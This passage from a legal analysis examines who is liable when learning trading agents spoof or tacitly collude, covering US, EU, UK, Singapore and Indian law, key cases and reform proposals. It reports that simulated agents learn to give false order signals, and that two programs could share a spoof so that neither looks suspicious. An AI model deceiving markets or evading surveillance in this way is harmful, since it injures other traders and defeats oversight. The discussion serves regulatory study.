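| His program contained rules for cancelling the large orders | Not as written rules, but tests could reveal the same behaviour |
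| His programmer testified that he wanted the program to act "like a decoy" | No |
| He had explained the program's logic under oath | Only the reward function and the training |

The first two rows are powerful evidence. Coscia's small orders were about 445 times as likely to trade as his large ones. These figures describe what a program did, and they were evidence of Coscia's intent because he had ordered a program that would do exactly that. The figures would be identical for all three imaginary firms, however, so a jury could not use them to tell the firm that knew from the firm that couldn't have known.

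### The developer who was not convicted

The case of Jitesh Thakkar shows how much depends on proof of what a person knew. Thakkar's company, Edge Financial Technologies, wrote software for Navinder Sarao, a London trader. Prosecutors linked Sarao's spoofing to the 2010 flash crash. One function of the software, called Back-of-Book, kept his orders behind everyone else's at the same price, so they were the last to trade. It also cancelled an order as soon as any part of it traded, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court Orders Illinois Software Development Firm to Pay Penalty and Disgorgement* (2020).

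Few features would suit spoofing better, but the prosecution failed. Perkins Coie's *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case* (2019) reports that the judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy during the trial because there was no evidence of an agreement with Sarao. The jury then split ten to two in his favour on the remaining charges, and prosecutors dropped the case. Thakkar's defence was that he had never met Sarao in person and knew only that Sarao wanted his orders to stay at the back of the queue. The company had earned about $24,000 for the work and received no share of Sarao's profits.

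The CFTC did better in a civil case, where the standard of proof is lower. In 2020 Edge accepted a court order finding that it had known what Sarao planned, and it paid $72,600. The CFTC dropped its claims against Thakkar personally, as Rosen (2020) reported in *CFTC agrees to dismiss Chicagoland software developer Jitesh Thakkar*. The order is a weak precedent because the two sides agreed to its findings without a trial.

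A developer who trains an agent on profit is less directly involved in the spoofing than Thakkar was. Thakkar's company wrote the instruction to cancel, but the developer of a learning agent may have written only "maximise profit", a goal shared by nearly every trading program. Prosecutors would need other evidence, such as a test report or a message showing that the developer knew what the agent had learned.

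### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade with each other

Singapore's highest court faced a similar problem in a contract dispute. B2C2, a cryptocurrency market maker, used software that always needed a price to work from. Its programmer, Maxime Boonen, had set a default price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency, in case the order book was nearly empty. In April 2017 a fault at the trading platform Quoine emptied the book and forced two customers to buy ether at any price. They bought about 309 ether from B2C2 for 3,092 bitcoin, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

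In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd*, Quoine argued that the contracts were void because B2C2 must have known that the buyers were making a mistake. But no person at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. Chief Justice Menon (2020) held for the majority that the court should look at what the programmer, Boonen, knew. Boonen had chosen the price mainly to protect B2C2 and keep the software running. He had not foreseen the chain of events that led to the trades, nor designed the program to exploit a mistake, so the contracts stood.

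The judgment is limited to "deterministic" programs, which it defines as those that always give the same output for the same input. A trained neural network with frozen weights usually meets that definition. But Menon looked at the programmer because such a program does only what its programmer has told it to do. That reason does not apply to a trained network, whose developer may have no idea what it will do in a given market. A court would therefore have to choose between following the definition and following the reason. SCL's *Explainable machine learning* suggests that the programmer's knowledge may not be the right test for machine learning. The law firm Kingsley Napley observed that the case would have been much harder if the computer had set its own price limits.

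Two parts of the reasoning would carry over better. Menon held that the relevant period for assessing knowledge runs from the programming until the contract is formed, and that the knowledge of the person running the program also counts. Someone who later discovers a problem and lets the program continue to profit from it therefore cannot rely on their earlier innocence. Menon also held that a programmer need not have foreseen the exact mistake, as long as they had the general type in mind. By analogy, a developer who expected an agent to learn some form of deception could not avoid responsibility because the agent learned an unexpected form.

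One of the five judges, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades. That test works equally well for a learning program, because it doesn't depend on what any programmer had in mind. The majority rejected it as artificial, since the parties had chosen to let their programs trade without a person checking the trades first.

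The case concerned contract law, and it does not bind courts outside Singapore. But judges elsewhere seem confident that they can deal with such problems. In a 2018 patent case, a judge of the UK Supreme Court noted that courts know how to identify the governing mind of a company and "will no doubt be able to do the same for robots". There is more reason for that confidence when a program's author can say what the program was for.

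### What an opaque model hides

Starkweather and Nelken pointed out in 2019 that courts in spoofing cases could infer intent from code and design documents. They argued that a neural network's code may reveal little.

This is right about the code, but the network's opacity is less of an obstacle to learning what its developers knew, because they still write messages, run tests and save results. A learning agent may even leave a better record than a hand-written program, since a firm can keep every version from its training and the profits of each. If developers added a penalty for spoofing, saw profits fall by two-thirds and then removed the penalty, that would be strong evidence of what they knew, and nobody would have to read the network's weights to find it.

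The greater danger is a firm that suspects its agent will learn to manipulate the market and deliberately avoids finding out. It can reward the agent only for profit, let it place and cancel orders freely, and never check for manipulation. The authorities would then have to prove that somebody at the firm suspected manipulation, when the firm had a reason not to create records that would show it. In a criminal case, they would have to prove this beyond reasonable doubt.

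Opacity can also hurt the firm. In an American spoofing case, the authorities have to prove intent, so they lose if nobody can explain the orders. Under Article 12, once the authority has shown that the orders gave a misleading signal, the firm has to prove that its reasons were legitimate. A firm that can't explain its own model will find that difficult, even if the reasons were good.

### Collusion without an agreement

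Spoofing gives a false signal, but the simulated traders of Dou and colleagues learned to trade cautiously and keep profits high while sending only genuine orders. If two firms' agents did this in a real market, competition law would seem the natural remedy.

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act applies only where there is a contract, combination or conspiracy. Competitors do not break it if they raise prices without any understanding between them, each expecting the others to do the same. In 1993 the Supreme Court described such tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful". EU competition law prohibits agreements and also "concerted practices", a looser form of coordination. But the Court of Justice has long accepted that firms may adapt intelligently to what their competitors do. In a 1993 case about wood pulp, it held that parallel prices prove coordination only if there is no other plausible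 explanation.

Learning agents provide another explanation. If two firms trained their agents separately and nobody communicated, the agents could have coordinated only by reacting to prices. In the noisy version of the simulation, they did not coordinate at all, since each had learned to be too cautious. It is hard to see an agreement in either case.

The law would probably apply in three situations. The first is when people agree to collude and use programs to carry it out. In 2015 David Topkins, an online poster seller, pleaded guilty in the US to fixing prices on Amazon using algorithms. The second is when competitors knowingly use a common system that limits competition. In 2016 the Court of Justice held that travel agencies could be liable if they knew that their shared booking platform had capped discounts and they did not object. Trading firms that bought the same agent, knowing that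 it competed less aggressively against copies of itself, would run a similar risk. Finally, a dominant firm may break the law by abusing its position, even if it acts alone, but few trading firms dominate a market.

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines treat a pricing algorithm much like an employee, so a firm cannot escape liability for an agreement by blaming its software. But this does not make independent learning an agreement. An American trading firm could also argue that the reasoning in a 2007 Supreme Court decision protects it. The Court barred an antitrust claim over share offerings because the claim would have conflicted with securities law.

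Article 12 does not fill this gap well. Small, genuine orders give no false signal about what the trader wants to do. One clause covers people who secure a dominant position and fix prices, but only if they are "acting in collaboration". A supervisor could argue that the agents held the price at an artificial level, but a court would need to know the competitive price to decide that, and this is known only in simulations.

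The firms whose planning agents inflated a price together and sold to trend followers face a greater legal risk. Article 12 specifically mentions orders that start or reinforce a trend and so mislead others about the price. Each firm could be liable for its own agent's orders, without proof of an agreement. Starkweather and Nelken describe another joint strategy, in which two programs learn to share a spoof so that neither would look suspicious alone. If one firm's program placed the fake orders and another firm's made the profitable sale, the first firm would still have given a false signal under European law, even though it earned nothing. US authorities would again need to find a person who intended the spoof.

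In 2018, the economist Joseph Harrington proposed prohibiting certain pricing programs instead of looking for an agreement. An authority would test whether a program rewards competitors for high prices and punishes them for low ones. This test would work quite well for the agents that used price triggers. It would miss the merely overcautious ones because they punished nobody, although they could harm other investors just as much.

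### How large is the gap?

Several legal scholars think machine learning undermines the present law. Yavar Bathaee argued in 2018 that tests of intent and causation fail when nobody can explain or foresee what a program does. He opposed both strict liability, under which a firm pays even if it did nothing wrong, and detailed transparency rules, because he thought they would hold back innovation and keep small firms out. He preferred a sliding scale, with the usual tests for programs that people supervise or can understand, and less demanding ones for programs that are autonomous or opaque. Under such a scheme, the firm that ignored the alert would probably be liable, but the outcome for the careful firm is less clear.

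*Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets* (Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl, 2021) applies the concern to trading. In their summary of the paper, Azzutti and Stiehl write that autonomous agents could discover old and new forms of abuse by themselves, and that rules based on intent and causation "can arguably cease to function" when that happens. Gina-Gail Fletcher similarly argued that year that American rules centred on scienter do too little to deter manipulation by algorithms.

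The usual reply is that the law already provides two routes to liability that don't require intent. Under Article 12, manipulation can be judged by the signal that trading sends to the market, and a firm can breach its supervision duties by failing to control its programs. A firm that breaks the testing rules in RTS 6 can be punished even if its agent never manipulated anything. In the US, CFTC Regulation 166.3 requires many CFTC-regulated firms to supervise their trading diligently. The compliance officer who closed the alert unread could put the firm in breach of that rule, although the spoofing ban would probably not apply.

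This reply is largely right about spoofing in Europe, where the criticism of intent is strongest against the criminal offences. It is weaker in the US, because a supervision charge is less serious than a manipulation charge and may also be hard to win. A&O Shearman's *CFTC Agrees To Dismiss With Prejudice Spoofing Action Against Energy Trading Firm* reports that the CFTC accused the firm of inadequate supervision and of spoofing by its chief executive, but later agreed to dismiss the case. The reply does little to address collusion, because an agent that trades cautiously may pass every test the rules require.

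The hardest case to judge is a firm that took every precaution anyone could ask for, but whose trading agent distorted prices anyway. Under American law, the traders who lost money to the agent may have no remedy. If the law exists to punish wrongdoing, this is not a gap, because the firm did nothing wrong. But the agent did as much damage as a deliberate spoofer, so it is a gap if the law exists to keep prices accurate.

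Supervision duties also counter a firm's incentive not to test for manipulation, which the debate about intent tends to overlook. When liability depends on what people knew, every test carries a risk for the firm, because a bad result is evidence against it. A firm that never tests is therefore safer in court than one that finds a problem and hesitates to act. A duty to test makes failing to test a breach in itself, without requiring anyone to prove intent on the part of an opaque model or the people who trained it.

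## Who answers for the harm: the firm, its managers, the developer or the supplier?

The trading firm is nearly always held responsible first, because the orders are its own and the rules do not let it pass its duties to a supplier. Its managers are held personally responsible only if their own conduct fell short. An outside developer is usually held responsible only if it knew, or in some cases recklessly ignored, what the software would be used for. The people who lost money to the model often recover nothing, even when a supervisor fines the firm.

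### The trading firm

Responsibility is easy to assign under a rule based only on the effect of orders, such as Article 12 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation. The firm placed the orders, so it broke the rule. EU countries must set the maximum fine for manipulation by a company at €15 million or 15% of its annual turnover, or higher.

Rules that require a guilty state of mind are harder to apply to a firm, because the law must attribute a person's state of mind to it. American law makes that attribution fairly easy. The Commodity Exchange Act treats whatever an employee does within the scope of the job as the act of the firm. If a developer saw an agent spoof in tests and released it anyway to make money for the firm, the firm could be liable even if no manager knew. The CFTC relied on this principle in 2020, when JPMorgan paid $920 million over spoofing by its traders. The CFTC also found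 that the bank had failed to supervise them.

Sometimes the relevant knowledge is split among employees. Suppose a developer at a firm knows that the agent's large buy orders rarely trade, and a trader there knows that the agent cancels them after each sale, but neither tells the other. In a 1987 case about unreported cash withdrawals, a federal appeals court held that a bank knew the sum of what its employees knew. Later courts have mostly refused to establish fraudulent intent by adding up what different employees knew, so the firm would probably escape a charge that requires intent.

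English criminal law used to convict a company only if its "directing mind", in practice someone close to the board, was guilty. Since December 2023 a company can also be convicted of certain economic crimes, including creating a misleading impression of the market, if a senior manager commits them while acting within their authority. A senior manager here is anyone with a significant role in running a substantial part of the business. The junior developer's knowledge might therefore be enough to convict the firm in Chicago but not in London.

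A charge of poor supervision avoids most of these difficulties, though the wording of the rule matters. The SEC can punish a broker for failing to supervise "another person" who breaks securities law. If an agent learned to spoof and no employee did anything illegal, there may be no such person. But the CFTC can prove a breach of its Regulation 166.3 by showing that supervision was inadequate, even if nobody manipulated anything.

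India has the most direct rule. Since February 2025, its securities regulator, SEBI, has made every firm it regulates "solely responsible" for the output of the AI tools the firm uses, whether built in-house or bought. A firm therefore cannot defend itself by blaming the supplier or the model. It is also responsible for the security of investors' data and for complying with the law. SEBI still has to show that the output broke some other rule, so a bad trade is not in itself an offence.

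The UK has reached almost the same position without a new rule. In November 2026 the FCA said that a firm and its senior managers remain responsible whether the firm builds a system in-house or buys it, as Albu reported in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026).

### Managers and "reasonable steps"

The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes named people responsible for particular parts of a firm's business. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the FCA or the PRA can act against one of them by showing that the firm broke a rule in the manager's area and that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent or stop it. Alternatively, the regulator can show that the manager breached the conduct rules, which require reasonable steps to keep the business under effective control and within the law. Either way, the regulator has to prove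 the failure. In 2016, Parliament dropped a plan to make senior bankers prove their innocence.

No post in the regime covers AI specifically, and the regulators told MPs that none is needed. The chief operations officer is usually responsible for technology and the chief risk officer for risk limits, but a head of trading remains responsible for what happens on the trading desk. Addleshaw Goddard thinks a head of trading would be unlikely to escape responsibility by pointing to the colleagues in charge of IT and risk.

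Addleshaw Goddard infers from older cases about computer systems that, to take "reasonable steps", managers should consider what a tool is for, what it depends on, how staff tested and approved it, and how well it performs. It concedes that detailed checks on a supplier's opaque model may be unrealistic. "Reasonable steps" can hardly include explaining every order, since nobody could do that for a deep neural network.

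One of those older cases suggests how far a manager might have to check a supplier's work. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform built by SABIS, a company in the same group, and many customers lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had failed to make sure the bank got enough evidence that SABIS was ready. It did not expect him to have checked the code himself. By that standard, a manager who accepts a supplier's word that a trading agent does not spoof is in a weak position. Seeing the results of independent tests would make that position much stronger. Most firms in the 2026 UK survey relied mainly on their suppliers' word.

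The previous section described a compliance officer who closed an alert unread, and a similar question arises about that officer's manager. The FCA would have a good case against the manager if they had received monthly reports of a growing backlog and refused to hire anyone, but a poor case if the team had enough staff and one person was careless.

Addleshaw Goddard gives a harder example from retail finance. A manager approves an AI tool that did well in tests, after hearing that it might sometimes fail unexpectedly. The tool then gives 95% of customers the same result as before, much faster, but fails the other 5% badly. The law firm sees strong arguments that the manager is not personally culpable, but calls the point arguable. The answer would depend largely on what the manager had been told. A manager warned of one failure in 10,000 was unlucky, but one warned of one in 20 accepted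 serious harm to many people in exchange for speed. The same distinction would apply to a trading manager if tests showed that an agent occasionally behaved like a spoofer.

In January 2026 the Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) called for FCA guidance by the end of the year, including on the level of assurance expected from senior managers when AI causes harm. The committee had heard that some managers struggled to assess the risks of opaque tools. In April the FCA replied by pointing to a 2024 update explaining how the regime applied to AI, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). In June the FCA repeated that it would not introduce new regulations for AI (FOW, 2026).

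The Mills Review, which the FCA commissioned on AI in retail finance, followed in July. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026) notes that no firm consulted asked for a different accountability model, but that clearer guidance could give firms more confidence. The review recommended that the FCA clarify how managers can show that they took reasonable steps.

The FCA published the guidance, *AI in financial services* (2026), on 19 October. It gives examples of good and poor practice on consumer protection, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, according to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). The FCA also warns of overreliance on AI providers, as O'Hanlon reported in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (2026). The lawyer David Rundle complained in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the guidance does little to clarify what regulators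 expect.

The FCA's November statement may be more useful to someone in charge of an opaque model. According to Albu, firms must show that they understand how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates, and which controls it needs in real time and under stress. A manager can know all of this without knowing why the model sent a particular order. But the statement mostly concerns consumer products, so it is only a rough guide for a firm that trades its own money.

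Managers fined under the regime must pay the fine themselves, because FCA rules forbid the firm to pay it. The Mills Review saw this as a safeguard in an AI race, when firms might otherwise treat fines as a cost of doing business.

Each year, firms must certify that certain staff below the senior managers, including those who approve the release of trading algorithms, are fit for their jobs. A bill introduced in the House of Lords in May 2026 would remove this certification regime from the main financial services statute, according to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026). The bill would also let firms notify the FCA of some senior appointments instead of seeking approval first. It leaves the question of reasonable steps to the regulators.

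The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among large economies, consulted in June on 12 "sound practices" for senior managers adopting AI (Investment Week, *FSB outlines guidelines for AI adoption by financial institutions*, 2026). These are proposals and would not by themselves make anyone personally liable.

### Developers and suppliers

A developer employed by the firm can be personally liable. Article 12 extends, in accordance with national law, to individuals who take part in a company's decision to carry out the abusive activity. That would include a developer who argued for releasing an agent known to spoof, but probably not one who only wrote the training code.

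American authorities usually pursue an outside developer for aiding someone else's offence. The CFTC must show that the developer helped wilfully, which in practice means that the developer knew about the scheme and wanted to further it. Thakkar's company accepted a finding that it had known what Sarao planned, but the criminal case against Thakkar himself ended without a conviction. The SEC has less to prove in securities cases, where reckless assistance is enough.

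Aiding also requires that somebody commit the main offence. Suppose a supplier sees its agent spoof in tests, hides the results and sells the agent to an unsuspecting firm. The firm has no intent to spoof, so there is no offence for the supplier to aid. But the Commodity Exchange Act also covers anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be an offence if they did it themselves, so the supplier could still be liable.

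A supplier that did not know about the spoofing will usually be liable only to the trading firm, under their contract. The firm has to prove that the supplier broke a specific promise, such as one to test the agent for spoofing. A trading loss alone is weak evidence of that, because no supplier guarantees profits. Suppliers commonly cap their liability, often at about a year's fees. English courts can strike out an unreasonable cap in a supplier's standard terms, but a trading firm with good lawyers will find it hard to show that a negotiated cap is unreasonable. English law also prevents a supplier from excluding liability for its own fraud.

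Under EU law, an investment firm remains fully responsible for important functions it outsources, and its senior managers cannot delegate their responsibility. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required contracts for critical technology to give the firm and its supervisors rights to inspect the supplier. These rights help the firm gather evidence, but they do not require the supplier to pay for the firm's losses.

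Supervisors are extending their oversight to the largest suppliers. The UK Treasury told MPs that it expected to make its first decisions in 2026 on which companies to designate as critical third parties, a status that would bring direct oversight. The Treasury Committee wanted it to designate the major AI and cloud providers. Designation is meant to stop one company's failure from disrupting the whole financial system, so a small developer of trading models is unlikely to qualify.

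A supplier's own activities can also bring it under the FCA's authority. *Our approach to Agentic AI* (FCA, 2026) addresses technology providers as well as financial firms, and *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026) reports the FCA's warning that calling itself a provider does not exempt a company from needing authorisation. A company that licenses a model for a firm to run is probably still a supplier. A company that runs the agent itself and chooses trades for customers may be managing investments, which requires authorisation, and it would then have many of the same duties as the firm.

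### Brokers and venues

A broker that gives clients direct access to a trading venue is responsible for its own controls. EU rules also make it responsible for ensuring that those clients follow the venue's rules. To punish the broker, a supervisor has to prove that its controls were inadequate, but doesn't have to prove that it knew about any manipulation.

In 2014 the American broker Wedbush paid a $2.44 million penalty and admitted that it had broken the Market Access Rule. It had let clients send orders through trading platforms whose risk settings it did not directly and exclusively control. Two of its officials also paid penalties. The same reasoning would apply to a broker that let a client's learning agent trade under limits the client could change.

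Venues rarely pay for harm done by a member's model. Their contracts limit their liability, and American courts give exchanges immunity for their work as regulators. Venues pay more often when their own systems fail. After its software malfunctioned during Facebook's first day of trading in 2012, Nasdaq paid a $10 million penalty and set up a fund of up to $62 million for members who had lost money.

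A trading venue can shift losses by cancelling trades. After Knight Capital's failure, the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six of the affected stocks. Knight had to keep its other trades, and its shareholders ended up with less than a third of the company after other firms rescued it.

### The investor who sued over an AI-run account

The best-known lawsuit over losses from AI trading concerned one investor's account and did not allege any harm to the market. Samathur Li Kin-kan, a Hong Kong businessman, put up $250 million of the $2.5 billion in the account, and the rest was borrowed. Tyndaris, an investment manager, ran the account using K1, an Austrian company's system that gauged investors' mood from news and social media. Li had seen simulations in which K1 returned more than 10%.

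On 14 February 2018 the account lost over $20 million, which was less than 1% of the total but about 8% of Li's own money. Li's company, VWM, stopped the trading. Tyndaris sued it in London for about $3 million in unpaid fees, and VWM counterclaimed for about $23 million.

VWM mainly argued that Tyndaris had exaggerated K1's abilities, and that a system as sophisticated as the one described would not have triggered the order that caused the loss. Tyndaris denied this and said it had never guaranteed a profit. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, an investor must first prove that a false statement persuaded them to sign the contract. The other side must then prove that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. This helps investors when a model is opaque, because a manager who cannot explain how the model works may struggle to justify confident claims about it.

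The parties in *Tyndaris v VWM* settled before trial, so no court ruled on any of these issues and the case set no precedent, although it is often cited as a landmark. It is mainly of interest because VWM brought its claim against the company that had sold it the service, not the company that had built K1, and did not need to show that K1 had made a bad decision. If VWM had won, Tyndaris would have had to decide whether to pursue the builder under a separate contract.

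Supervisors can punish exaggerated claims even if nobody loses money. In 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000 to settle SEC charges that they had made false statements about their use of AI.

### Traders on the other side

A trader who lost money to a spoofing agent has no contract with the firm behind it and usually doesn't know which firm that was. In the US, these traders can sue for manipulation of futures prices, but they have to prove their own losses and, for most claims, somebody's intent. They generally sue only after the authorities have investigated. The $920 million JPMorgan paid included about $312 million for the victims, and the bank later settled a private lawsuit over precious-metals futures for $60 million.

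In Europe, the right to sue depends on national law. Germany's highest civil court held in 2011 that the ban on manipulation then in force protected the market as a whole and gave individual investors no claim for damages. In the UK, the FCA can order compensation for market abuse. It first used this power against a listed company in 2017, when Tesco agreed to compensate investors who had paid too much for its securities after a misleading profit forecast, at an estimated cost of £85 million. Such an order spares victims a lawsuit, but the FCA must still work out who traded at a false price and how far that price was from the correct one.

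### Why the EU's product and AI laws offer little help

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products, including software and AI, put on the market from 9 December 2026. Victims do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A court can also presume that a product was defective if its technical complexity makes proof too difficult and a defect is at least likely. These rules seem well suited to harm caused by opaque models.

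But the directive covers only death, injury, damage to property and loss of data suffered by individuals. It excludes purely financial loss, as well as property and data used only for work. If a faulty trading app deleted a customer's family photographs and lost their savings, the customer could claim under the directive for the photographs but not for the savings. A trading firm could not claim for either kind of loss, because it is not a natural person.

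A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped a little more. It would have let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output, so victims would not have had to trace the cause through the model. They would still have had to prove the fault, such as a breach of a legal duty meant to prevent that kind of harm. National law would have decided whether they could recover financial losses. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

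The AI Act gives people who lose money no right to compensation. Its list of high-risk uses omits algorithmic trading. The Commission can add uses on its own only within areas already on the list and only for systems that threaten health, safety or fundamental rights. A risk of disorderly markets would not obviously qualify, so adding trading would probably require amending the Act. Suppliers of large general-purpose models must, however, give documentation to businesses that build on them. A firm whose trading agent runs on a language model could use those documents in its tests, though they are unlikely to contain much about order books.

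### One loss, followed through the chain

Suppose a British firm rents a trading agent for £400,000 a year. The contract obliges the supplier to test it for spoofing and caps the supplier's liability at one year's fee. The supplier skips the test. The agent spoofs for a month and takes £3 million from other traders, while the firm ignores an alert and its broker fails to report suspicious orders. All the figures are invented:

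| Step | Who pays | Who receives it | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation ordered by the FCA | Firm | Traders who lost | £3,000,000 |
| Fine for manipulation and poor surveillance | Firm | The Treasury | £2,000,000 |
| Investigation and legal costs | Firm | Its advisers | £600,000 |
| Fine for failing to take reasonable steps | Head of trading | The Treasury | £80,000 |
| Fine for failing to report | Broker | The Treasury | £500,000 |
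| Claim for breach of contract | Supplier | Firm | £400,000 |

The firm made £3 million, paid out £5.6 million and received £400,000 from the supplier, so it lost £2.2 million. The supplier has in effect refunded a year's fee, although it made the first mistake by skipping a test.

Even without the cap, an English court might not let the firm recover the fine from the supplier. In 2010 the Court of Appeal stopped the supermarket chain Safeway from recovering a competition penalty from its former directors and employees, because the law had imposed the penalty on Safeway for its own wrong. Firms therefore tend to bear their own fines, and contracts mostly redistribute the other costs.

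The traders receive the £3 million here only because the FCA ordered compensation. If the FCA had added that sum to the fine instead, the firm would have paid the same amount, but the money would have gone to the Treasury and the traders would have had to sue for compensation.

By contrast, a careful American firm that had tested the agent itself and received no alert would probably have broken no rule. So it might well keep the profit, and the other traders would bear the whole loss.

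### Proposals to change who pays

Breeden said in June that "more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks may be needed" for autonomous agents (quoted in Berchem, *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*). Academics and legislators have suggested several such frameworks, and a simple calculation shows how they would affect how much care a firm takes.

Suppose a precaution costs a firm £1 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of £50 million of harm from 10% to 5%. The precaution is worth buying because it prevents an average of £2.5 million of harm a year. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, so a firm that could afford to pay the full £50 million would buy the precaution. But a firm with only £15 million can't pay more than that, so the precaution would cut its expected payments from £1.5 million to £0.75 million a year.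 That saving of £0.75 million is less than the £1 million cost, so the firm would be better off financially without the precaution.

Under a negligence standard, a firm pays only if it was careless. The same firm would then owe nothing if it bought the precaution and an average of £1.5 million a year if it did not, so it would buy the precaution. For thinly funded firms, negligence can therefore encourage more care than strict liability does. But the remaining 5% risk, an average loss of £2.5 million a year, falls on everyone else. A firm that ignores this loss may run a dangerous model it would have left switched off under strict liability.

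Strict liability is attractive when nobody can explain a model, because the victim does not have to prove what the developers should have done differently. But every profitable trade has a counterparty, and no one proposes that good forecasters compensate theirs, so the law would still need to define which losses are wrongful. Azzutti (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation*, recommends a "harm-centric" definition of manipulation, combined with several layers of criminal and administrative liability. That would close much of the gap left by rules that require proof of intent. It would work best for spoofing, where one can compare prices before and after the fake orders, and worst for collusion, where nobody knows what the competitive price would have been.

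Critics also fear that strict liability would drive small firms out of the market. That is partly the aim for firms that cannot pay for the harm they risk causing, but strict liability would also deter small firms that have safe models and cannot afford to prove it. A negligence standard would burden these firms less, provided that the rules clearly define sufficient testing. RTS 6 already specifies much of that testing in Europe. A negligence standard would add more in the US, where it could hold the firm that ignored its alert liable without punishing the careful one.

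Negligence is harder for a victim to prove, because the evidence is on the firm's computers. Legislators could reverse the burden, so that a firm whose agent gave false signals has to show that it tested and monitored the agent properly. Test results and saved versions of the model would be enough to show this, so firms could not fairly object that they were being asked to prove a negative. A firm that had kept neither would have little excuse. Reversing the burden would also remove firms' incentive to avoid testing.

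Compulsory insurance would address the case of the firm with only £15 million, because the insurer would pay the victims. The insurer could also charge less to firms that buy the precaution. In 2020 the European Parliament proposed strict liability with compulsory insurance for high-risk AI, but limited compensation for economic loss to €1 million, far too little for a serious trading failure. Insurers would also have little data for setting premiums, and the losses could come all at once. If 50 firms each have a 1% chance of a £10 million claim in a year, the average cost is £5 million a year. If all 50 rent the same agent, the average may be the same, but the insurer could pay nothing for 99 years and £500 million in one. It would then need a large reserve or a public guarantee, and small firms might be unable to pay the premiums. Still, an insurer that knew which firms shared a model would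 have a strong reason to charge them extra for sharing it, which no supervisor does today.

The most radical idea is to make the program a legal person. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider this status for the most sophisticated robots. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against it, and by 2020 the Parliament had decided that it was unnecessary. Supporters say it would give victims a clear defendant with its own fund. But someone would have to put money into the fund, and insurance can compensate victims without creating a new legal person. Prison would not deter a program, and a fine would change its behaviour only if developers built the fine into its reward function, which they can already do without this status. The firm could also keep the profits and leave the program with the debts. Firms can already do something similar by running the program in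 a subsidiary with very little capital, so raising the minimum capital for such subsidiaries would help victims more than letting them sue the program.
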